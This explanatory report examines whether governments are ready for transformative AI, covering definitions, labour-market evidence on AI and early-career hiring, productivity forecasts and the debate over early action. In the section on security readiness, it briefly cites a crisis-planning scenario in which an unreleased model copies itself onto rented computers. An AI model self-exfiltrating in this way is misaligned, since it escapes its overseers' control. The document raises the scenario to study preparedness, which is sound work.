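# Are governments prepared for transformative AI? Institutional capacity, policy attention and research on social effects

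## What would it mean for a government to be prepared for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A government is prepared for it if it can notice and analyse AI's effects on jobs, wages, tax revenue, public institutions and daily life, then decide on a response and carry it out in time to matter.

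The subject has drawn attention because many economists and AI researchers expect such effects within years. The economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that leading laboratories now predict AI systems that can match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains within a decade, though they grant that both the date and the feasibility are uncertain. All three also helped organise the "We Must Act Now" statement, which urges policymakers to start building institutions for the change (Forbes, 2026).

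### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" while choosing priorities for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added more concrete descriptions, any one of which is enough. AI would probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that sets off such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. The last description covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and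 similar technology, if it became the main driver of a change that large.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to what an AI system can do, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for it with ten groups of abilities taken from human intelligence testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly on the ground that human cognition is not very general.

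AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads scientific papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological development enormously, but lacks many other human abilities. It is also possible that a system with the full mental range of an adult would change little for years because firms were slow to adopt it. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their AGI score as a direct predictor of automation, and they use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. The outcome is what matters to a labour ministry, which has to deal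 with unemployed clerks whether or not the software that took over their work would pass a test of general intelligence.

"On the scale of the Industrial Revolution" is still a loose phrase. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found all four definitions they collected ambiguous and proposed separating levels of change. In their historical comparisons, nuclear weapons changed warfare but left most of the economy unchanged, electricity spread through nearly every industry, and neither affected output and living standards as broadly as the Industrial Revolution did. Usage also varies among economists. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, uses the term for systems that approach mastery of all cognitive work, which is close to AGI.

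*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to the technology and business writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It doubles in about 70 years if it grows by 1% a year, in 23 years at 3% and in 14 years at 5%. This threshold makes the definition testable but is of little use as a warning, because statisticians can confirm several years of faster growth only after those years are over.

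### Three kinds of readiness

Three different abilities go by the name of AI readiness, and a government can have any one of them without the others.

Most official measurement concerns governments' use of AI in their own work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, scores central governments on this. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* counts national strategies, ethical oversight bodies and the use of AI in public services, among other things. The consultancy Oxford Insights long based its international ranking on a similar question, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) have since widened to include how governments manage the social and economic transition. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that results depend on an agency's routines, data and lines of accountability,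 and that focusing mainly on the model's quality is a mistake. Even if a tax office got all of this right and answered letters in half the time, that would not help the finance ministry replace income tax revenue if wages fell.

Readiness for security emergencies means being able to respond to sudden, dangerous events. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) study loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers, and they ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, does some of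 the groundwork.

Economists who warn about transformative AI find governments inadequately prepared for economic and social change. This kind of readiness is also harder to rehearse. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger event because it fixes the moment when a crisis begins. Changes in the labour market seldom have one, and can go on for a long time before people agree that anything has happened. The response falls to the ministries for finance, work, education and welfare, which do not normally run emergency drills.

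### Four stages, and one invented case

Preparedness in this economic and social sense has four stages: noticing an effect, analysing it, deciding on a response, and delivering it. An invented case shows what each involves. In a country with a labour force of 30 million, employers usually hire 100,000 school leavers and graduates a year into junior office jobs such as bookkeeping, data entry and customer correspondence. Within twelve months that number drops to 65,000, because employers are no longer replacing all the juniors who move up or leave, though they have dismissed no one.

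Officials could easily miss this. Even if all 35,000 young people who would otherwise have had these jobs counted as unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.12 percentage points, and many of them will not count, because they stay in education or take work in a shop. Administrative data, the records that governments collect in running taxes, benefits and services, could give an earlier sign, since employers report new staff to the tax office. But if those records include each worker's age and employer but not their occupation, officials who looked could see that insurance companies were hiring fewer people under 25, but not which jobs had gone. Measures of national output also miss some of AI's effects, such as free digital goods and higher-quality personalised services, according to work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz that Agrawal and colleagues describe.

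Once someone has noticed the fall in junior hiring, analysts must explain it. High interest rates could have caused it, or a weak economy, or firms moving office work abroad. AI could also have caused it, through either displacement or augmentation. Displacement means that people lose jobs or tasks because AI does them, as when software keeps the books that a trainee used to keep. Augmentation means that AI makes people more productive in work they keep. This could also reduce junior hiring, if each experienced bookkeeper now handles twice as many accounts and the firm needs fewer beginners. The right remedy depends on the cause. Cheaper credit might revive hiring that high interest rates had held down, but it would do little for trainees whose tasks no longer exist.

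Analysts in this position often use estimates of occupational exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, would significantly affect at least half of the tasks in about 19% of American jobs. Exposure does not measure job losses. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, whose study Agrawal and colleagues also summarise, found that many highly exposed American workers are well placed to adapt. They counted 7.2 million who are highly exposed and have little capacity to adapt, concentrated in clerical and administrative roles. In the invented case, the analysts could use such figures to identify junior office jobs as worth a close look. To find out why hiring fell, they would need a comparison, such as one between firms that adopted AI and similar firms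 that did not.

Suppose the analysts do that work and conclude that AI explains most of the drop. Ministers could subsidise employers who take on trainees, pay for retraining, open unemployment benefit to people who have never had a job, or wait. Xavier discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench a poor measure, while one that waits for fuller evidence leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime. Ministers may also disagree about whether the problem is bad enough yet to justify spending. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block action altogether. If ministers reach no decision, the analysts' report will not help the 35,000 unless an automatic trigger is already in place. This is a rule, agreed by politicians in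 advance, that starts a policy when an indicator crosses a set level. For instance, a hiring subsidy might begin when job starts among people under 25 fall 20% below their five-year average. Such a rule settles the argument early, but it works only if someone is already collecting the data.

A government that has good statistics and legislates promptly can still fail to deliver help. Suppose parliament votes to extend unemployment benefit to young people who cannot find a first job. The existing system calculates payments from past earnings, and these applicants have none. Programmers must alter the software, officials must write rules on what counts as looking for work, and local offices must find staff to see tens of thousands of new claimants. If the software is decades old and the offices already have a backlog, the money arrives late or goes to the wrong people.

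Because the response needs every stage to work, moderate weaknesses compound quickly. If a government had an independent 80% chance of getting each of the four stages right, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A government that can pay everybody quickly partly avoids this problem, because it needs to know less about who has lost what. But this is far more expensive. Paying £1,000 to each of the 35,000 young people costs £35 million, while paying the same amount to everyone in the labour force costs £30 billion.

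### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between the first clear sign of an effect and the day a response reaches people. Suppose reliable data take one year to collect, legislation takes two years, and a new benefit system takes two more to build. A government that begins at the first clear sign and takes these steps one after another has a working response after five years. These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary by country and measure.

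In the invented case, five years of hiring at the lower rate means 175,000 missed first jobs, and someone who left school at 18 is 23 when the first payment arrives. The calculation also assumes that the problem stays the same size. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, point out that institutions have often failed to take fast growth seriously until it was too late. For example, the International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast that growth in solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. At that rate, an industry triples in size in five years. If an effect of AI doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, when the response took effect.

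A government can avoid some of the delay by starting before the sign appears. If it already collects the right data every month, the first year shrinks to weeks. If it has also passed a law with an automatic trigger, it avoids the two years of legislation, leaving only the time needed to build the benefit system, unless it has built that in advance too. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare early because recruiting scarce experts, setting up channels for information and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. They write mainly about regulating AI as a security risk, but a benefit office needs recruits, data and legal powers as much as a regulator does. They also assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years.

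A government can start preparing early and still prepare for the wrong thing. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues recall that the resulting preparations did not anticipate transmission by people without symptoms, the defining feature of COVID-19, and so served the country badly when it arrived. Similarly, a retraining scheme for bookkeepers would help little if hiring next fell among junior programmers. Monthly hiring data and a benefit system that staff can adapt within weeks would be useful in either case.

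### State capacity, analytical capacity and policy attention

These stages depend on different resources, which are easy to confuse. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through staff, data, money, law and working systems. Analytical capacity, the part of state capacity that produces knowledge, consists of statistics, models, scenarios and expert staff. Policy attention is the time, money and legislative effort that officials and politicians give to an issue. Noticing and analysing depend mostly on analytical capacity, deciding depends on policy attention, and delivery depends on the rest of state capacity.

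A government can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another. A country with a good statistical office might document the fall in junior hiring every month while its benefit system cannot register a claimant with no work history. Another might be able to send money to any citizen within a week but not know which citizens AI has affected. In a third, ministers might give speeches about AI and jobs every month while the labour ministry employs nobody who can distinguish displacement by AI from the effects of a downturn.

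New institutions usually improve only part of a government's preparedness. In June 2026 the UK government founded the AI Economics Institute (AIEI), which studies AI's economic effects. This is a form of social-impact research, which examines how a technology affects work, income, institutions and daily life, rather than how to build it or make it safe. Such an institute can strengthen the country's analytical capacity, but it does not rewrite the software that pays benefits and cannot require ministers to read its findings.

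Policy attention is also the least durable of these resources, because a minister's interest may end with a reshuffle, while staff and computer systems tend to remain even after an election. An American presidential term lasts four years and a British parliament at most five, so in the illustrative five-year sequence the politicians who see the first sign may well have left office before anyone receives a payment. Their successors would have to keep funding a benefit system for a problem that someone else had identified.

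## How large are AI's economic and social effects so far, and what is forecast?

By the end of 2026, economists had found no clear rise in overall unemployment that they could attribute to AI. The strongest sign of harm is among young people seeking their first office jobs, but researchers still disagree about how much of it is due to AI. Over the same period, AI systems improved far more than the labour figures changed. Forecasts range from unemployment of 10–20% within a few years to a modest rise in productivity over a decade.

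### Unemployment

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026 as the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One economist whom Rainey quotes took the report as a sign of full employment, with few people left to hire, while others found it alarming.

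National totals cannot show whether AI is involved, so economists compare occupations by their exposure to AI. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from a Stanford University economic policy institute, compares the most exposed fifth of American workers with the least exposed fifth. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), a think tank, also found a larger rise among the least exposed workers. This suggests that the job market is weakening for everybody.

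Economists at the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, see more of a link between AI exposure and difficulty finding work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. Workers there were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs faster than before. Borovickova and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also found that job-finding rates had fallen more among highly exposed workers. SIEPR's two figures are so close that a different exposure index could reverse their order.

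Part of the disagreement comes from how the main US household survey classifies unemployed workers. It records them under their most recent occupation, even if they are looking for a different kind of job. For example, a graduate who worked in a café and now wants to be a bookkeeper counts as an unemployed café worker. The Dallas Fed points out that AI could therefore raise unemployment among young people without the rise appearing in the figures for exposed occupations.

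The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, avoids this problem by tracking how quickly the mix of occupations changes. If AI were displacing many people, the mix should shift unusually fast. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reports that in October 2025, with 33 months of data, the lab found the mix changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions. A year later the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against a large, general shock, but it is less informative about a small group such as 23-year-old programmers, who barely affect the national mix.

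### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also used a model, which is not limited to announcements, to estimate AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

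The count may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI. Researchers at SIEPR think that some companies were freeing up cash to invest in AI, or reversing over-hiring during the pandemic. The monthly figures are also erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job cuts, found that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of the month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on jobs is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months, but a few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies prefer to give, could produce such a swing.

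AI investment has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few of them would suit people laid off from work such as graphic design. The bank sees job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. In August it described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but a memo from late October said they had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

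### Hiring of early-career workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on young workers. The researchers use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, and follow the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers match job titles to occupations, rank the occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into five groups.

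Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

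Two further results make AI a plausible cause. Firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, as one would expect if software took over beginners' tasks, but did not dismiss them at a higher rate. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude models to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use Claude to assist their own work.

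The authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks weaken the case considerably. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups drops from 18% to 9%. That adjustment may be too strong, because AI may affect graduates by doing what universities teach. Without it, the estimate may include the harm that the pandemic did to students' education. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was also 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but about 2 in a large national government survey, where the margin of error included zero.

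Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, dispute that AI was the main cause. In *Looking for the Ladder*, a response to an earlier version of the study, they show that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, and exposed jobs are concentrated in finance, information and professional services, which the two economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Advertisements for senior jobs fell roughly in parallel with those for junior ones.

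They also point out that narrow age bands can make a general hiring freeze look as if it targeted junior jobs. Suppose an occupation employs equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, and stops all hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

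This criticism explains the start of the decline better than its continuation. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, after interest rates had stabilised and then fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found almost no change when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, though they concede that their measure of sensitivity may not fit office work well. SIEPR's review notes that, with newer controls, the fall in entry-level employment becomes notable only in 2024, when AI was better and more firms were using it. AI has probably contributed to the decline since then, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

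Data on recent graduates' unemployment are inconclusive. The rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual jump in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. They compared the figures with previous summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching. Both this result and the ADP findings could be right if graduates who don't get programming jobs take other work, since they then count as employed.

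Young people may not be the only group at risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are being hurt the most. A labour ministry faces a different problem when a 45-year-old loses a job than when a 22-year-old never gets one, and hiring data alone would show only the second.

### Why exposure does not predict job loss

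The International Monetary Fund estimates that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks AI could perform or enhance, according to the assessment that the UK government's AI and Future of Work Unit published in January 2026. The fund expects AI mainly to assist about half of these workers. The other half, roughly a third of the workforce, do jobs in which AI is more likely to replace human labour. The assessment notes that nobody has extensively tested such measures of exposure to AI against what later happened to jobs.

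Several things have to happen before an exposed task becomes a lost job. The employer must adopt AI, and Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that actual use covered only a fraction of the tasks AI could feasibly do. The employer must then use AI to replace people's work, which is only one of its uses. Even then, higher demand may preserve jobs. If each bookkeeper handles twice as many accounts and lower prices bring in twice as many clients, the firm needs as many bookkeepers as before.

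Occupations that are highly exposed to AI do not necessarily lose jobs. Software development is among the most exposed, yet SIEPR reports that online job advertisements for developers grew faster over the year to mid-2026 than those for other occupations.

In a large Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) compared people and firms that use AI with those that do not. They found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even for people who used AI intensively every day. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or cut jobs at an unusual rate. In a newer American study that SIEPR cites, employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, though this may be because growing firms are more likely to adopt it.

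British data are as hard to interpret as American data. One study in the assessment found that job advertisements fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI, but returned to their original level after about 20 months. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. Yet hospitality, which has little exposure, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

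The assessment names five things that the evidence cannot yet establish:

- whether AI adoption causes changes in employment or earnings, as opposed to interest rates or other economic conditions;
- which occupations and groups face the greatest risk or opportunity;
- how many new jobs AI creates;
- how quickly workers can move into new or changed roles;
- how the tasks within each occupation are changing.

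A ministry designing a retraining scheme would need most of these answers: whom to train, for which jobs, and how long the move takes.

### Use of AI and its effect on output

Estimates of how many people use AI at work vary with who is asked and what is counted. SIEPR and Lichtenberg give these American figures for 2026:

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Workplaces that use AI for any business function (Census Bureau) | 25% |
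| Employed people who say they use AI at work (household survey) | over 40% |
| Customers of the payments company Ramp that pay for AI | over 50% |
| Employees who use AI at work, according to executives | over 80% |

Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, so the adoption rate is lower when measured by workplace than by worker. Ramp's customers include unusually many technology firms. According to the assessment, only about one in five UK firms used AI or planned to, and fewer than a third of employees in adopting firms used it.

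Controlled comparisons mostly find that AI speeds up individual tasks. In one call centre that SIEPR describes, staff with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems per hour overall. The least skilled solved 30% more, while the most skilled did not improve. Results were worse where users had to judge the advice themselves. Less skilled Kenyan entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits with an AI adviser than without one, because they acted on generic suggestions that did not suit their businesses.

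Faster tasks do not necessarily mean more finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

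At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding but produced only 1.3 times as many releases. The rest of the extra coding may have gone into improvements that did not need a release, or been held up waiting for people to review, test and approve it. A manager who counts code changes and a statistician who measures the value of software sold could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same firm.

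### Capabilities and labour data

AI's abilities have changed much faster than these figures. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Over nearly the same period, the Yale Budget Lab continued to find no clear effect on employment.

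This does not mean that AI can do 41% of jobs, because a freelance project comes with a brief and a definite end, while an employee also has to work out what is needed, deal with colleagues and answer for mistakes. More importantly, the ADP data end in June 2026, and many of the studies above cover earlier years. They therefore measure the effects of weaker systems that firms had only begun to adopt, and are poor evidence of how the models of late 2026 will affect employment.

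### Effects outside work

Evidence on social effects is thinner, and few governments collect any regularly. Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, have caused the most public concern. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users before it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported. Lawsuits can reveal serious individual cases but cannot show how common such harm is or how many children the service helped.

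In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use a chatbot daily for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

Experiments on learning provide better evidence, though they cover few settings. Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The experiment used GPT-4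 in one subject at one school, and cannot show how years of daily use affect a child's education.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps or harms trust in information. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a chatbot they had instructed to argue against a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Someone else could instruct a chatbot to argue for the theory. A trial of individual conversations also cannot measure whether large amounts of generated text and images make people trust all sources less.

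AI may also narrow the range of ideas. SIEPR describes an experiment in which AI improved weaker writers' stories but made the stories more alike. It also describes a study in which scientists who adopted AI published more papers, while the number of topics studied fell. Schools and research councils could easily miss this narrowing because each person's work looks better.

### Forecasts

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of job losses from AI, warning that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.0% in late 2026, but his forecast period runs until 2030. Other industry leaders disagree. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and note that Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected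 more displacement by now than has occurred. All three run companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on, and none of these statements came with a model that others could check.

*AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that any net effect on employment so far is probably positive. That may be true, but it would not refute Amodei's claim, which is about the next few years.

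Economists expect much smaller productivity gains than AI developers' predictions imply. According to the UK assessment, the OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, output per worker would be about 4% to 13% higher than it would be without AI. This would be valuable to a country whose productivity is around 20% below America's, but it is well short of a new Industrial Revolution. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks it can do, and the number of tasks has been changing within months.

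For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. AI could put many people out of work long before it reaches this very demanding milestone.

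These dates leave governments with very different amounts of time to prepare. With the illustrative lead time of five years, a government that began in late 2026 would have its response working in late 2031, about 15 years before the superforecasters' date and a year after Amodei's latest date.

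## Should governments act before the evidence is clear?

Governments have to decide how much to prepare while economists still disagree about what AI has done to jobs so far, and even more about what it will do next. This is the "evidence dilemma" again, in which acting early and waiting both carry risks. The sharpest disagreement is over steering AI, which means influencing the kinds of AI that companies build and how employers use it. Proposals to collect better data and build systems that can respond quickly have much wider support.

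### The "We Must Act Now" statement

Four economists organised the best-known call for early action: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (on leave at Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models. They released it on July 13, 2026, with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

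The signatories of the four-sentence text state that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They want economists, governments and the heads of technology companies to start studying these economic effects immediately, and to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

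The signatories come from the political left and right and include the economists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

Some signatories had been sceptical of large claims about AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is well known for doubting that AI will greatly raise productivity. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that recent advances have made him more worried about disruption in the near term. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, quotes Acemoglu as saying that he felt unable to sign the first version and helped revise it. Acemoglu says his most important reason for signing was the call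 to steer AI, which he has advocated for more than a decade, so his signature does not mean that he now accepts the boldest forecasts.

The statement contains no policies, budget, timetable or probabilities, and Axios attributes its broad support to this vagueness. It uses only "may" and "could" to describe these effects of AI, so someone who gives transformation a 5% chance could sign it, as could someone who expects it by 2030. This makes the signatures poor evidence of agreement about jobs. A month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* surveyed 16 leading economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected a net loss and three expected net growth, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

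Smith declined to sign because he did not know what he would be endorsing. He thought that if the organisers later published specific proposals, readers would associate him with those too. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's post, compared the statement to a joke from the British comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. But DeLong was not sure he would have refused to sign.

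### The argument for preparing early

The case for early preparation starts from uncertainty about how AI will progress. OECD researchers have drawn up scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster growth, and Xavier notes that they found too little evidence to rule out any of them. A government that plans for only one of these scenarios is taking a large risk.

Institutions also take years to build. Part of the delay is political. Winter and Bullock point out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Recruitment adds to the delay, because AI companies can pay experts many times a government salary. If AI's effects arrive before the institutions that have to deal with them, a government that waits for proof will respond too late. Korinek argues in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies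 decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years.

This conclusion depends on how quickly the transformation happens. If a government needed five years to prepare a response and waited for the first clear sign before starting, it would miss all of a five-year transformation but only the beginning of a 30-year one.

Governments can prepare for AI early without regulating it early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid overregulating AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it well later. Their example of a rule that came too early is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. It had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind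 it. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

An earlier draft of the essay listed five assumptions, and the published version keeps four of them, slightly reworded:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
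- A technology with both civilian and military uses, and major consequences for national security, will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governing it well requires institutions that take years to build, so governments cannot wait until it exists.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance (draft only).

The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that transformative AI is possible and that governments need a long lead time to prepare for it. There might be nothing to prepare for if transformative AI were impossible, and governments could wait if preparation were quick. The two authors want governments to keep their options open because the future is uncertain. A government that knew what was coming could simply adopt the right policy. The assumption about national security supports regulating AI developers, but a labour ministry can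 justify collecting better hiring data without it. The argument also works without the assumption that benefits outweigh risks, which is mainly a reason to avoid heavy restrictions.

The argument depends just as much on an unlisted claim, that preparation itself does little harm. Winter and Bullock expect their measures to impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, which is plausible for some of them. One reporting rule, which the US government proposed and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also recommend protecting whistleblowers, testing advanced models, hiring more experts than current work requires, and using automatic triggers. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

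Bullock (2026) expects most people to prefer this approach to the status quo, including those who want strict regulation and think the approach is too weak. He concedes that libertarians may see it as giving the government tools to intervene and trusting it not to invent reasons to use them.

### The case against steering

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is one of the statement's strongest critics. He had already argued against Acemoglu's calls for early attention to AI in an essay subtitled "Just Relax" (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*). Cochrane hopes that AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age. He objects that the signatories admit they do not understand AI's effects but still want policymakers to steer it.

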